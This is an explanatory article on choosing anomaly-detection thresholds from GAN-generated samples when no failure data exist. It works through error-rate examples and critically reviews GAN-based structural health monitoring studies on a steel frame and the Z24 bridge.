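# Setting Anomaly-Detection Thresholds with GAN-Generated Samples When No Failure Data Exist

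## How an alarm threshold works and what is missing without failure data

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for observations that differ from a system's usual behavior. Banks use it to catch fraudulent card payments, hospitals to flag suspicious scans, and engineers to monitor bridges, turbines and production lines for damage. A typical detector compares each observation with normal data, which were recorded while the system worked as intended, and gives it an anomaly score. The less the observation resembles the normal data, the higher the score. If the score exceeds a fixed value, called the threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

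Someone has to choose the threshold. This is fairly routine with a good record of past failures, because they can score both the failures and the normal data, then set the threshold to separate the two with an acceptable rate of false alarms and missed failures. But many systems have no such record. An undamaged bridge, for example, has produced no damage data, and people don't want to damage it just to collect some.

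Some engineers and researchers therefore use artificial data. They train a generative model, a program that learns to imitate a dataset, and use the scores of its samples to set or check the threshold. The model is usually a generative adversarial network (GAN) or, more recently, a diffusion model. The samples may be extra normal data, which help estimate only the false-alarm rate, or imitation failures, which help estimate only the rate of missed failures.

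### Two error rates

The false alarm rate is the share of normal observations that score above the threshold. The miss rate is the share of real anomalies that score at or below it. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, write P⁺ for the probability distribution behind the normal data and P⁻ for the one behind the anomalies. With s(x) for the score of an observation x, and T for the threshold, the two rates are:

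false alarm rate = Prob( s(x) > T ) when x comes from P⁺

miss rate = Prob( s(x) ≤ T ) when x comes from P⁻

Each formula contains only one of the two distributions, so an engineer with plenty of normal data can estimate the false alarm rate at any threshold by counting false alarms, but can't estimate the miss rate from normal data alone.

Suppose a detector's scores on normal data follow the Gaussian distribution N(0,1), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores on failures follow N(3,1). The midpoint threshold, T = 1.5, raises false alarms on 6.7% of normal scores and misses 6.7% of failures. Raising the threshold to 3 cuts the false alarm rate to 0.135% but misses half of all failures. For a sensor that produces one score an hour, that change reduces false alarms from about 585 a year to about 12. Whether the reduction is worth the extra misses depends on how much harm each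 kind of mistake does. Ruff and colleagues suggest tolerating more false alarms where a miss does serious harm, as in medical diagnosis, and fewer in continuous monitoring, where the volume of data would otherwise overwhelm the operator with alarms.

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, which is the probability that a random anomaly scores above a random normal observation. In the example, the AUROC is 0.983 whether the threshold is 1.5, 3 or 300, so a high AUROC shows that a good threshold may exist but not what it is.

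### What normal data leave open

An engineer without failure data can still set the false alarm rate. The simplest way is to use a high percentile of the scores from a sample of normal observations as the threshold. Conformal and extreme-value methods refine this idea. *Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-Signal Consistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection* (2026) sets the threshold of a train-door monitor at a percentile of the scores on normal door cycles, and the choice of percentile determines the tolerated level of false alarms.

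The miss rate stays unknown because it depends on how failures score, which can't be determined from normal data. In the running example with T = 3 and the same normal data, the detector misses 50% of failures if they score N(3,1), 2.3% if they score N(5,1), and 97.7% if they score N(1,1).

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no detector can escape this problem, however good it is. "Out-of-distribution" means coming from a distribution other than the one that produced the training data. They showed that for essentially any score, there are anomaly distributions on which the detector does no better than random guessing, even if the score uses perfect knowledge of the normal distribution. This happens because a score reduces an observation, which may contain thousands of measurements, to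 one number, so many different observations share the same score. If failures only shift probability among observations with equal scores, they differ from the normal data, but their scores have exactly the same distribution. In the example, the scores of these failures would also follow N(0,1), and a threshold of 3 would miss 99.865% of them.

Detectors are still useful, but any reported miss rate has to come with a description of the failures it covers. That description is often only implicit. Ruff and colleagues point out that some well-known methods in effect assume that anomalies are spread evenly over the whole range of possible data. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a formula. The ideal rule accepts x as normal if the ratio h₁(x)/h₂(x) is large enough, where h₁(x) is the density of normal data at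 x and h₂(x) is the density of anomalies there. Since nobody knows h₂ in advance, the standard workaround replaces it with a constant.

Much published work still uses failure data to set the threshold. *DQS* (2025), a paper on time-series monitoring, criticizes many supposedly unsupervised methods for setting their thresholds with labelled data, for instance by picking the value that gives the best test result. *K⁴* (2025), on anomalies in computer logs, calls tuning on held-out labels "an unrealistic luxury in real deployments". The practice continues in the latest GAN detectors. *SAGEGAN* (2026) describes a GAN-based malware detector and reports its balanced accuracy at a threshold chosen on a validation set that includes known malware. This is fine when malware samples are available, but the resulting accuracy does not indicate what an operator without any would get.

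### How a GAN is trained

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced GANs, which consist of two neural networks, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The generator, G, turns a random input z, called the latent variable, into a sample G(z), such as an image or a stretch of sensor signal. The discriminator, D, estimates the probability that a sample is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with competition improving both until the fake money passes for genuine.

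Training alternates between the two. The programmer takes a batch of real observations and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts the discriminator to label them more accurately. Then the programmer generates a fresh batch and adjusts the generator so that the discriminator rates its output as more likely to be real. This repeats many thousands of times. In symbols, the two networks play a game over one quantity:

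V(D, G) = E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

The first term averages over real observations x and the second over random inputs z. Training updates the discriminator to increase V and the generator to decrease it.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p(x) / (p(x) + g(x)), where p is the density of the real data and g that of the generated data. It outputs 0.75, for example, where real observations are three times as common as generated ones. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the game has a single solution, at which the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data exactly (g = p) and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere.

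That theorem assumes networks of unlimited capacity. Real networks have a fixed size, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimisation methods, notes that the game then loses the mathematical properties that the classical convergence guarantees require. One common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator turns many different random inputs into nearly the same output, so its samples vary much less than the real data.

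A GAN has no formula for the probability of an observation, so the only way to get a percentile from it is to draw samples and count. Its training objective, V, is an average, and observations in the far tail make up a tiny part of it. A generator can therefore get the tail badly wrong with almost no effect on V, even though the tail determines where a strict threshold goes.

### Generated normal data and generated failures

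A synthetic normal sample is a generated sample meant to follow the distribution of the normal data. These samples help set the threshold for a target false alarm rate, because the normal data an engineer already has include few scores in the tail. For example, a target of 0.135% puts the threshold at the 99.865th percentile of the normal scores. Out of 1,000 normal observations, only one or two will score above that point, which leaves very little data to estimate it from. A trained generator can quickly produce a million more samples. Research on bridge monitoring has set thresholds this way.

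Setting the threshold from generated samples assumes that their scores have the same distribution as the scores of real normal data, including in the tail. In the running example, the correct threshold is 3. If the generator has partly collapsed and its samples' scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1, the 99.865th percentile falls at 2.4, and the real false alarm rate is 0.82%, six times the target. On the hourly sensor, this means about 72 false alarms a year instead of 12. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the threshold rises to 4.5. False alarms practically disappear, which may look like success, but the detector misses 93% of real failures. Drawing more samples doesn't correct either error, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong percentile more precise.

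At least this kind of error is possible to catch. Run the detector on 10,000 fresh normal observations: a correct threshold should produce 13 or 14 alarms, whereas 2.4 will produce about 82 and 4.5 almost certainly none. (Of course, an engineer with 10,000 normal observations to spare could have set the threshold on those directly.)

A synthetic anomaly is a generated sample that stands in for a failure nobody has observed, and it is used to estimate the miss rate. This requires the much stronger assumption that real failures will score like the synthetic ones. Suppose the synthetic anomalies are too obvious and score N(5,1), while real failures score N(3,1). An engineer who sets the threshold at 2.5, midway between the normal data and the synthetic anomalies, will expect to miss 0.62% of failures but will actually miss 30.9%, about fifty times as many. The AUROC would not reveal this error.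 It is 0.9998 against the synthetic anomalies, mainly because they are easy to detect.

Synthetic anomalies can also be too subtle. If their scores follow N(2,1), the midpoint threshold is 1, and the detector catches nearly all real failures but raises a false alarm on about one in six normal observations. Operators soon notice that many false alarms, whereas a threshold set too high because the synthetic anomalies were too obvious can go unnoticed until something breaks.

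| How the engineer sets the threshold | T | False alarm rate | Real miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, using real failures, N(3,1) | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Midpoint, using synthetic anomalies, N(5,1) | 2.5 | 0.62% | 30.9% |
| Midpoint, using synthetic anomalies, N(2,1) | 1.0 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 99.865th percentile, generated spread 1 (correct) | 3.0 | 0.135% | 50% |
| 99.865th percentile, generated spread 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.82% | 27.4% |
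| 99.865th percentile, generated spread 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.0003% | 93.3% |

In the fourth row, the generator is perfect and the false alarm rate is exactly as intended, yet the detector misses half of the failures. Synthetic normal samples, however good, contain no information about failures.

A single bell curve also hides the differences between kinds of failure. Lau and colleagues give the example of a detector whose only known anomalies are patients with high blood pressure. It may class a patient with very low blood pressure as normal, because such readings are rare among healthy people but even rarer among the known patients. Similarly, if synthetic anomalies include cracks but not corrosion, a detector could class corrosion as normal. Steinbuss and Böhm (2020), in *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones*, observe that outliers can deviate from normal data in infinitely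 many ways, so a generator can't cover them all.

*FLASH* (Das, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the more direct tests of how well thresholds set on synthetic anomalies work in practice, though it uses a commercial image generator instead of a GAN. The system starts from photographs of flawless products. A vision-language model (a model that handles both pictures and text) proposes a plausible defect, and the image generator paints it in. The system then cuts the defect out, checks it, and pastes it onto many other flawless photographs. Das and colleagues calibrated detectors' thresholds on these synthetic anomalies and tested them on MVTec AD 2, a public collection of industrial inspection images that includes real defects. Thresholds from synthetic anomalies reached an F1 score of 78.1%, against 83.6% for thresholds from real ones. The F1 score combines the share of alarms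 that are correct with the share of defects caught.

A loss of 5.5 points is modest, and would probably be acceptable to a factory with no defect images. But besides flawless photographs, the system used a configuration file listing the types of defect to expect in each product category, so someone had already made the key assumption about failures. Inspectors of bottles or fabric can draw up such a list with some confidence, but doing so for a one-off structure is much harder. Das and colleagues could measure the loss only because their test collection contained real defects. Without them, the size of the loss would be unknown, and *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection in Data Scarcity* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation for its own generated defects.

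### What researchers have used GANs for

Threshold-setting is a minor use of GANs in anomaly detection. Sabuhi, Bezemer and colleagues (2021), in *Applications of Generative Adversarial Networks in Anomaly Detection*, systematically reviewed 128 studies published between 2017 and early 2020. Medicine was the largest area of application at 19%, followed by surveillance at 15% and network intrusion detection at 13%.

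In 90 of the 128 studies, researchers trained a GAN on normal data and used the GAN itself as the detector. Most of these detectors are modeled on AnoGAN, a method for medical images. For each new image, AnoGAN searches for the latent variable that generates the closest match. A generator trained only on healthy tissue should have trouble imitating diseased tissue, so a poor match means a high anomaly score. Other detectors use the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sample is real, and treat a low probability as a sign of an anomaly. Both designs produce a score, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

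Another 34 studies used GANs to generate additional data, always including anomalies. Typically the researchers had a few real anomalies and wanted more to train a classifier. The gains were mostly slight. In one study of heart abnormalities, GAN samples raised accuracy from 81.93% to 84.19%, while older data augmentation methods reached 83.12%. None of the 128 studies generated normal data alone, and Sabuhi and colleagues attribute this to normal data usually being abundant. The review therefore has little direct evidence on either way of setting a threshold without failure data, because the studies that generated anomalies generally had real ones to learn from, and none generated normal data to fill out the tail.

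Newer work has shifted towards other generators. *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research from 2019 to 2024, lists mode collapse and unstable training as the main weaknesses of GANs. Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a sample by removing the noise step by step, avoid mode collapse and cover the training data more fully, though they take longer to produce each sample. This should reduce the risk that the generated samples vary too little, but it does not make generated failures more realistic when those failures are absent from the training data.

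Sabuhi and colleagues found that only 27 of the 128 studies, or 21%, evaluated the data that their GANs generated. Six of those relied on people looking at the samples, and the most common numerical measures compare images pixel by pixel or by visual structure. Only two studies evaluated generated time series, the form that most sensor readings from bridges and turbines take. Even a careful comparison of images would not show whether the scores of generated samples have a spread of 0.8, 1 or 1.5. Checking the spread requires running the samples through the detector and comparing their scores with those of real normal data, particularly near the threshold.

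## Bridge and steel-frame monitoring: a threshold set on generated normal data

Structural health monitoring uses sensors on a bridge or building to detect changes in how it vibrates. Engineers can record ordinary vibration within minutes of installing the sensors. In *System-reliability based multi-ensemble of GAN and one-class joint Gaussian distributions*, Soleimani-Babakamali, Sepasdar and colleagues (2021) used a GAN to set an alarm threshold from a few minutes of ordinary vibration. Their generator produced synthetic normal samples, and they set the threshold high enough that these samples almost never raised an alarm. They used real damage data only afterwards, for testing.

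They tested the method on two structures that other researchers had deliberately damaged. The Yellow Frame is a one-third-scale steel frame at the University of British Columbia with 15 accelerometers and removable braces. Its dataset covers the intact frame and 20 configurations with braces missing. The Z24 Bridge crossed the A1 highway between Bern and Zürich. In the month before its demolition, engineers damaged it in stages, for instance by lowering a pier by up to 95 mm and rupturing up to 6 of 16 tendons (the steel cables that keep the concrete in compression).

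### From vibration to anomaly scores

The method cuts the accelerometer signals into short windows, one second long for the Yellow Frame and two seconds for Z24. It then uses a Fourier transform to measure the strength of each frequency in a window, and these strengths, each capped at ten, become the data. A Yellow Frame window has 500 frequencies for each of 15 accelerometers, or 7,500 numbers, and a Z24 window has 100 frequencies for each of 18 channels, or 1,800 numbers. Nobody knows in advance which frequencies future damage will affect, so the method compresses the data much less than many other monitoring methods do.

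The GAN trains on the first 100 windows from the Yellow Frame (100 seconds of vibration) or the first 75 from the Z24 bridge (150 seconds). The generator makes each window from 200 random numbers. Training runs for a fixed 5,000 rounds on the frame and 2,000 on the bridge because there is no clear criterion for when to stop.

After training, the discriminator becomes the detector. If D(x) is its estimate of the probability that window x is real, the anomaly score is:

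S(x) = −log₁₀ D(x)

A window that the discriminator rates as 50% likely to be real scores 0.30. At 10% the score is 1, and at one in a million it is 6.

A second, simpler score works as a cross-check. For each channel, the method computes three quartiles of the vibration energy, which gives 45 numbers per window for the frame and 54 for the bridge. It fits a joint Gaussian distribution to these numbers in the training windows. The score of a new window is its negative log-likelihood under that distribution, divided by the average for the training windows. Seventy-five training windows are very few for fitting a 54-dimensional Gaussian, which has 1,485 separate variances and covariances. On the Yellow Frame, the Gaussian score was noisy and often exceeded its threshold when nothing had changed.

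### The alarm rule and the reliability index

Single windows are too noisy to judge one at a time, so the detector judges a group of consecutive windows together. Soleimani-Babakamali and colleagues call the resulting list of scores a vector, and they tried vectors of 10, 20 and 40 windows on the frame and 5, 10 and 25 on the bridge. The alarm rule has three elements, each with its own threshold:

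- Element I fails if the 20th percentile of the GAN scores exceeds T₁, so about 80% of the windows have to score high.
- Element II fails if the median Gaussian score exceeds T₂.
- Element III fails if the 80th percentile of the GAN scores exceeds T₃, so about 20% of the windows are enough.

The detector raises an alarm if Element I fails, or if Elements II and III fail together.

The researchers chose the thresholds using a method from structural reliability, where engineers calculate how likely a load is to exceed a beam's strength. Here the anomaly score is the load and the threshold is the strength, so a "failure" is a false alarm on a vector of generated normal windows. Engineers express the failure probability as a reliability index, β, which is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves the same probability in the upper tail of a normal distribution. The researchers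 chose β = 3, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.0013.

Suppose each element fails with probability p, independently of the others. The system stays quiet if Element I holds and Elements II and III don't both fail, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − p²). The probability of an alarm is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)(1 − p²) = p + p² − p³

Setting this equal to 0.00135 gives p = 0.001348. Each element's probability is close to the full 0.00135 because Element I can raise an alarm alone, while Elements II and III would fail together only about twice in a million vectors. The paper gives each element's reliability index as 3.012, but the exact value is 3.0004. The difference seems to come from rounding 0.00135 down to 0.0013. Independence is a simplification, since Elements I and III use the same GAN scores, but the error it can cause at this step is limited because the alarm probability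 can't exceed 2p, or 0.27%, however the elements are correlated.

The researchers then find the thresholds by Monte Carlo sampling. The generator produces a vector of synthetic normal windows, the detector scores them, and the program records the relevant percentile for each element. Repeating this 5,000 times gives a histogram for each element, and the researchers set the threshold so that only a share p of the histogram, about seven draws, lies above it. The generator behind these draws was trained on 100 or 150 seconds of real vibration.

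### Different percentiles in tuning and in use

The rule that the researchers tuned on generated data is slightly different from the rule they deployed:

| Element | Score | Percentile in tuning | Percentile in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | GAN | 80th | 20th |
| II | Gaussian | 50th | 50th |
| III | GAN | 50th | 80th |

For Element I, the switch adds a safety margin. The researchers wanted the threshold to withstand extreme scores among the generated samples, while the deployed detector ignores a few noisy windows. They made the opposite switch for Element III because they wanted it to fail more easily than Element I.

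Both changes are large. If each vector has ten windows whose scores are independent draws from N(0,1), for generated and real normal data alike, tuning Element I on the 80th percentile puts T₁ at about 2. In use, the 20th percentile would exceed 2 less than once in a billion vectors. Tuning Element III on the median puts T₃ at about 1.1, and in use the 80th percentile would exceed that in roughly one vector in six. Element I would then almost never raise a false alarm, Element III would often raise one, and the false alarm rate would depend mainly on Element II, which uses the noisy Gaussian score.

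These figures are only illustrative, because real windows aren't independent. A passing truck or a gust of wind can raise the scores of a whole vector at once. Still, the 0.135% false alarm rate describes the tuned system on generated data, and the deployed system has a different rate even if the generator is perfect.

### The filter for odd samples

Some generated windows are poor imitations. When the generator's random input falls in a region rarely sampled during training, the output may look unlike anything the structure would produce. Such windows can get very high scores, and a few of them can raise the threshold a lot because it depends on only a handful of the highest scores. On the Yellow Frame, the histogram for the Gaussian score had a long tail of such windows. Soleimani-Babakamali and colleagues warn that without a filter, the threshold would grow so large that the detector would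 detect nothing.

Their filter fits a mixture of two Gaussian distributions to each histogram, splitting the scores into a low cluster and a high one. If the mean of the high cluster is more than twice that of the low one, the filter deletes the high cluster and fits a new mixture to what remains. The ratio required for deletion rises to three on the second pass, four on the third, and so on, so that the deletions stop quickly. The filter changed only the Element II histogram for the intact Yellow Frame, but it changed all three histograms for Z24, which were noisier.

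Some filter is probably necessary, but this one removes the same part of the distribution that the threshold depends on. If it deletes 50 of 5,000 draws, the threshold for p = 0.00135 leaves about seven of the remaining 4,950 above it. The histogram doesn't show whether the deleted draws were bad samples or accurate examples of rare but normal behavior. If they were bad samples, the threshold is correct. If they were accurate, 57 of the original 5,000 draws lie above the threshold, and the element's failure rate is 1.1%, more than eight times the target.

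The cutoffs of two, three and four are also arbitrary. The filter keeps all of a high cluster whose mean is 1.9 times that of the low one, but deletes the whole cluster if its mean is 2.1 times as high. Ratios also mean little for scores near zero. GAN scores of 0.05 and 0.15 correspond to windows that the discriminator rates as 89% and 71% likely to be real. That difference is little evidence that the second group is defective, but the filter would delete it because the ratio is three.

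### Results on the frame and the bridge

In the main experiments the detector has a "dynamic baseline". When it finds a change, the researchers train a new GAN on the changed structure and set new thresholds, so the damaged state is then treated as normal. On the Yellow Frame, the detector found all 20 changes without delay at every vector length. It raised 3 false alarms in 1,818 vectors (0.165%) with 10-window vectors and 1 in 909 (0.11%) with 20-window vectors. For 40-window vectors, the paper's count is inconsistent, with one false alarm in 404 vectors (about 0.25%) in the results section but two in the conclusion.

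On Z24, the detector found all seven types of damage with no false alarms, but it missed some changes in severity. It distinguished 20, 40 and 80 mm of pier lowering but not 80 mm from 95 mm. It also did not distinguish two failed anchor heads from four, or four ruptured tendons from six. The researchers suggest that more of the same damage may change the frequencies similarly, and they consider these misses less important than missing a new type of damage. That is reasonable for a first alarm, but an owner who keeps a damaged bridge open under observation might disagree, because the observation is meant to catch changes such as two more ruptured tendons.

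The researchers also tried a "static baseline", in which the thresholds come from the intact structure and never change. This is closer to the usual problem of detecting a first failure. The static baseline found all the damage on both structures, including the different severities, with no false alarms. However, there was very little normal data to test for false alarms. The intact Yellow Frame has 1,047 seconds of data, which leaves about 47 vectors of 20 windows after training. A detector with a 6% false alarm rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising no alarm on 47 vectors. Z24 has 25 vectors, so a detector with an 11% false alarm rate would have about the same chance.

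A detector may also catch all the damage because the damage is large, even if its threshold is far too high. *Zero-Shot Transfer Learning for Structural Health Monitoring using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Soleimani-Babakamali, Soleimani-Babakamali and colleagues, 2022) lists the Yellow Frame's lowest natural frequency in each configuration. It is 7.62 Hz for the intact frame, and removing braces reduces it by 4% to 38%. Damage on working bridges can be much subtler. *An Edge-Computing Reference Architecture for Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring* (Yan, 2026) analyzes a Belgian railway bridge whose natural frequencies shifted by only 0.3% to 2.7% when engineers strengthened deficient connections.

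### Intended and observed false alarm rates

Because the thresholds come with a stated failure probability, they can be checked against the outcome. Soleimani-Babakamali and colleagues repeated the Yellow Frame experiment with 10-window vectors at six values of the reliability index, this time with 12,500 Monte Carlo draws. The table compares their false-alarm counts with the number each index implies. The last column shows how many draws should lie above each element's threshold.

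| Reliability index | Intended rate | Implied false alarms in 1,818 vectors | Observed false alarms | Observed rate | Draws above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 288 | 90 | 4.95% | 1,770 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 41 | 20 | 1.10% | 278 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 2.5 | 3 | 0.165% | 17 |
| 3.5 | 0.023% | 0.4 | 3 | 0.165% | 3 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.06 | 3 | 0.165% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.0005 | 2 | 0.11% | 0.004 |

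At an index of 3, the setting used in the rest of the paper, the intended and observed rates agree well. This seems to be partly luck, because the rates disagree in the other rows. At 1 and 2, the detector raises far fewer false alarms than intended, perhaps because of the switch of percentiles. Above 3, the observed rate hardly changes, although the intended rate falls by a factor of several thousand. The detector raised two false alarms at an index of 5, where even one would have been surprising if the intended rate were right.

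Part of the problem is that 12,500 draws are too few to distinguish an index of 4 from one of 5. A histogram needs at least 30,000 draws to have one above the threshold for an index of 4, where the tail probability is 0.003%, and about 3.5 million for an index of 5. The small differences between the rows for 4 and 5 probably come from randomness in training and sampling, or from the way the program extends the histogram.

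More draws would fix only that part. The remaining false alarms are real vectors whose scores exceed nearly anything the generator produced, so the real normal data have, at least occasionally, a longer tail than the generated data. Higher thresholds also delayed detection. At an index of 4 the detector was late to flag one of the damaged configurations, and at 5 it was late for two.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.165% would produce about 14 false alarms a day, because a monitor that judges a new vector every 10 seconds makes 8,640 decisions a day. The 1,818 vectors in the experiment cover only about five hours. To get one false alarm a year, the owner would need an index of about 5, but at the rate observed for that setting, the monitor would raise around 3,500 a year.

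### Does generated data vary enough?

The tuning assumes, as Soleimani-Babakamali and colleagues state explicitly, that generated data vary at least as much as unseen normal data from the same structure. If so, real normal samples should rarely exceed a threshold that generated samples rarely exceed. The researchers did not compare the two spreads directly. They show training-loss curves and plots of individual generated windows, and the false alarm counts serve as an indirect check.

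That check covers only short-term variation. Each Yellow Frame configuration has between 9 and 20 minutes of data, and each Z24 measurement has 325 windows, or about 11 minutes. The GAN trains on the first part of a recording, and the false alarm count comes from the rest, which covers only the next few minutes.

It also leaves open whether the detector responds to damage or just to a new recording. Every damaged state comes from its own session, perhaps with different wind, traffic or temperature. The Z24 data include three reference measurements, and an obvious test would have been to train on one and see whether another raised an alarm. The researchers used only the second. They left out the first and skipped the third on the grounds that evaluating a detector requires only one reference. (The third wouldn't have been a perfect control, because it followed the experiments on the pier and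 foundation, but it would have been informative.)

Over a year, weather is likely to matter more than anything in those 11 minutes. Temperature changes a bridge's stiffness and therefore its natural frequencies, and a generator trained on 150 seconds of vibration cannot learn the effects of frost or summer heat. Joseph, Quaranta and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning architectures for data-driven damage detection in nonlinear dynamic systems*, point out that a nonlinear structure's response can also change considerably as the forces on it vary, which makes damage hard to tell from ordinary behavior. In a short survey that included the 2021 GAN method, Mousavi and Gandomi (2022), in *Deep Learning-based Unsupervised Methods for Real-Time Condition Monitoring of Structures*, found no study that dealt with environmental change, scarce baseline data and threshold-setting together. A longer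 Z24 record covers about a year before the damage tests, but the GAN experiments used only the last month.

Yan used real data to set a separate threshold for each bridge, at the median plus 2.5 standard deviations of the scores on normal windows that the detector had not trained on. For Gaussian scores this implies a false alarm rate of 0.62%. The observed rate was 0.56% on a Swiss viaduct, over a temperature range of 7 to 26 °C, and 1.11% on the Belgian railway bridge. In a preliminary version, the anomaly score drifted with the overall strength of the vibration (correlation 0.89), which Yan corrected by subtracting each window's average level. The detector still did not detect damage well. It flagged only 35% of the windows from before the Belgian repair, and could barely separate the recordings before and after a fracture in a Swedish bridge (AUROC 0.62).

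### Mode collapse and the discriminator's bias

Even in constant weather, the generated scores can be wrong in two opposite ways. Mode collapse can narrow their range, which makes the threshold too low. *Special Topics in Structural Dynamics & Experimental Techniques, Volume 5* lists mode collapse among the most common problems in training GANs on vibration data, along with a discriminator that overpowers the generator.

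The second cause is specific to this design, in which the discriminator that scores the generated windows was trained for thousands of rounds to classify them as fake. Training pushes the scores of the 100 real windows towards zero and the scores of generated windows up. New normal windows belong to neither group, so they may not score like the generated ones.

For example, a discriminator might rate its training windows as 99% likely to be real, new normal windows as 10% likely, and generated windows as 0.1% likely. The scores are then about 0, 1 and 3. A threshold that generated windows rarely exceed must be above 3, so the detector would miss damage that scores 2.5, even though the healthy structure's windows score far lower. A score of 1 for new normal windows is realistic. In one Yellow Frame run, windows from an unchanged structure scored around 1, which means the discriminator rated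 them as probably fake.

Better training doesn't simply remove the bias. If the GAN reached its theoretical ideal, the discriminator would output 0.5 for both real and generated data, and every normal window would score 0.30. The generated scores would be unbiased, but the theory doesn't predict how that discriminator would score damage, which is absent from both sets. In practice, the method depends on the discriminator keeping some advantage over the generator, and that advantage inflates the scores used to set the threshold.

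Mode collapse lowers the threshold and the discriminator's bias raises it, so the two can partly cancel out. A false alarm rate close to the target, like the one at an index of 3, is therefore weak evidence that the generator is accurate. Scoring a few hundred held-back normal windows would reveal a mismatch such as real scores centered on 1 and generated scores centered on 3, though that is too few windows to estimate the far tail accurately.

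### The thesis on imperfect thresholds

The lead author's master's thesis, *On the Effectiveness of Dimensionality Reduction for Unsupervised Structural Health Monitoring* (Soleimani-Babakamali, 2022), takes up these problems. It shows how a discriminator that overfits its training windows can lead to a badly placed threshold. Damage then goes undetected even though the scores clearly rise when it begins.

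The thesis uses a simpler alarm rule, which drops the Gaussian score and raises an alarm when the median GAN score of a vector exceeds a single threshold. Its filter is also simpler and harsher. It splits the generated scores into two clusters, always discards the higher one, and sets the threshold at the highest remaining score. The thesis also drops the reliability index and the target false alarm rate. Its threshold may depend on how many samples are generated, because the maximum of a sample generally rises with the number of draws.

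To correct a misplaced threshold, the thesis rescales it as real data arrive:

updated T = T × (running average of incoming scores) / (mean of generated scores)

If the generated scores average 3 and give a threshold of 4.5, but the scores for incoming normal vectors average 1, the updated threshold is 1.5. This largely removes the discriminator's bias, provided the real and generated scores differ only in scale. The update uses real normal data from the structure to set that scale, while the generator still determines the shape of the distribution.

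The correction also lets the threshold follow the seasons, but it doesn't distinguish slow changes in weather from slow damage. In the example, the threshold is 1.5 times the running average. If corrosion makes the scores rise steadily from 1, starting on the first day of monitoring, the average rises half as fast as the scores. The alarm then sounds only when the score reaches 3, whereas a fixed threshold of 1.5 would have caught the damage much earlier. Sudden damage is easier to detect. After 50 vectors that score 1, a jump to 6 raises the threshold only from 1.5 to about 1.65. Yan's thresholds carry a similar risk because they need refreshing on a schedule to follow environmental drift.

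The thesis tests the method on 11 states of the Yellow Frame and 11 of a laboratory model of a stadium grandstand at Qatar University, where the damage consists of loosened bolts. It doesn't use Z24. The results come from GANs at five stages of training and are averaged over different orders of the damage states. With all 15 sensors on the Yellow Frame, the detector found 94.0% of the changes with a false alarm rate of 0.47%. With three sensors it found 94.4%, but the false alarm rate rose to 5.27%.

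The three-sensor result clearly reflects a wrong threshold, because the scores separated the states as well as before. The area under a modified ROC curve, which doesn't depend on a fixed threshold, was 0.980 in both cases. In another analysis, Soleimani-Babakamali adjusted the thresholds after the fact to eliminate false alarms, and the three-sensor detector still found an average of 9.3 of 10 changes, the same as with the original thresholds. Better thresholds would therefore have removed the false alarms without reducing detection, but using the generated samples did not produce those thresholds. Finding them took test results that an operator wouldn't have, and Soleimani-Babakamali acknowledges in the thesis that this analysis is no longer unsupervised.

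With all the sensors, the same adjustment raised the average only from 9.087 to 9.090 changes out of 10, so the generated threshold already worked well there. On data compressed to ten numbers per sensor by principal component analysis, the adjustment raised detections from 5.3 to 6.7. On the grandstand, the detector had no false alarms with either all ten sensors or two, and Soleimani-Babakamali suggests that its thresholds may have been higher than necessary. The same procedure therefore set the threshold about right in one setting, too low in another and possibly too high in a third. Without damage data, an operator would have had trouble telling which, unless there were a great many false alarms.

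### Later versions

The 2021 method later appeared in a journal as *A system reliability approach to real-time unsupervised structural health monitoring* (Soleimani-Babakamali, Sepasdar and colleagues, 2022). The paper uses the same reliability analysis and two test structures, and again reports finding all the categories of damage with few or no false alarms. It places more emphasis on the claim that the method needs no prior information about a structure, because the GAN learns from the incoming data.

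A second journal paper, *Toward a general unsupervised novelty detection framework in structural health monitoring* (Soleimani-Babakamali, Sepasdar and colleagues, 2022), focuses on overfitted discriminators, which it describes as a probable result of small training sets. It reports 95% detection accuracy from 100 seconds of training data, and finds that its threshold tuning held up even with an overfitted discriminator if the network was an LSTM, a type designed for sequences. The method also takes a majority vote among generators and discriminators saved at different stages of training, which reduces false alarms. Voting should help with errors that vary between stages, but not with errors that every stage shares, such as those caused by training data that includes no cold days. By October 2022 the lead author's doctoral dissertation, *Toward a General Novelty Detection Framework in Structural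 Health Monitoring* (Soleimani-Babakamali, 2022), had made the overfitted discriminator part of the design.

In the transfer-learning study, from December 2022, Soleimani-Babakamali and colleagues went back to setting the threshold on real data. They trained a discriminator on one structure, using its damage data to help choose the best version, and applied it to another for which they had only normal data. They set the threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations of the scores on real normal windows from the second structure, with a minimum of 0.30, the score of a window that the discriminator rates as equally likely to be real or fake. If the scores are Gaussian, 0.135% of them lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, the same percentage as for a reliability index of 3. The average F1 scores on the three test structures, including Z24, were between 0.975 and 0.992.

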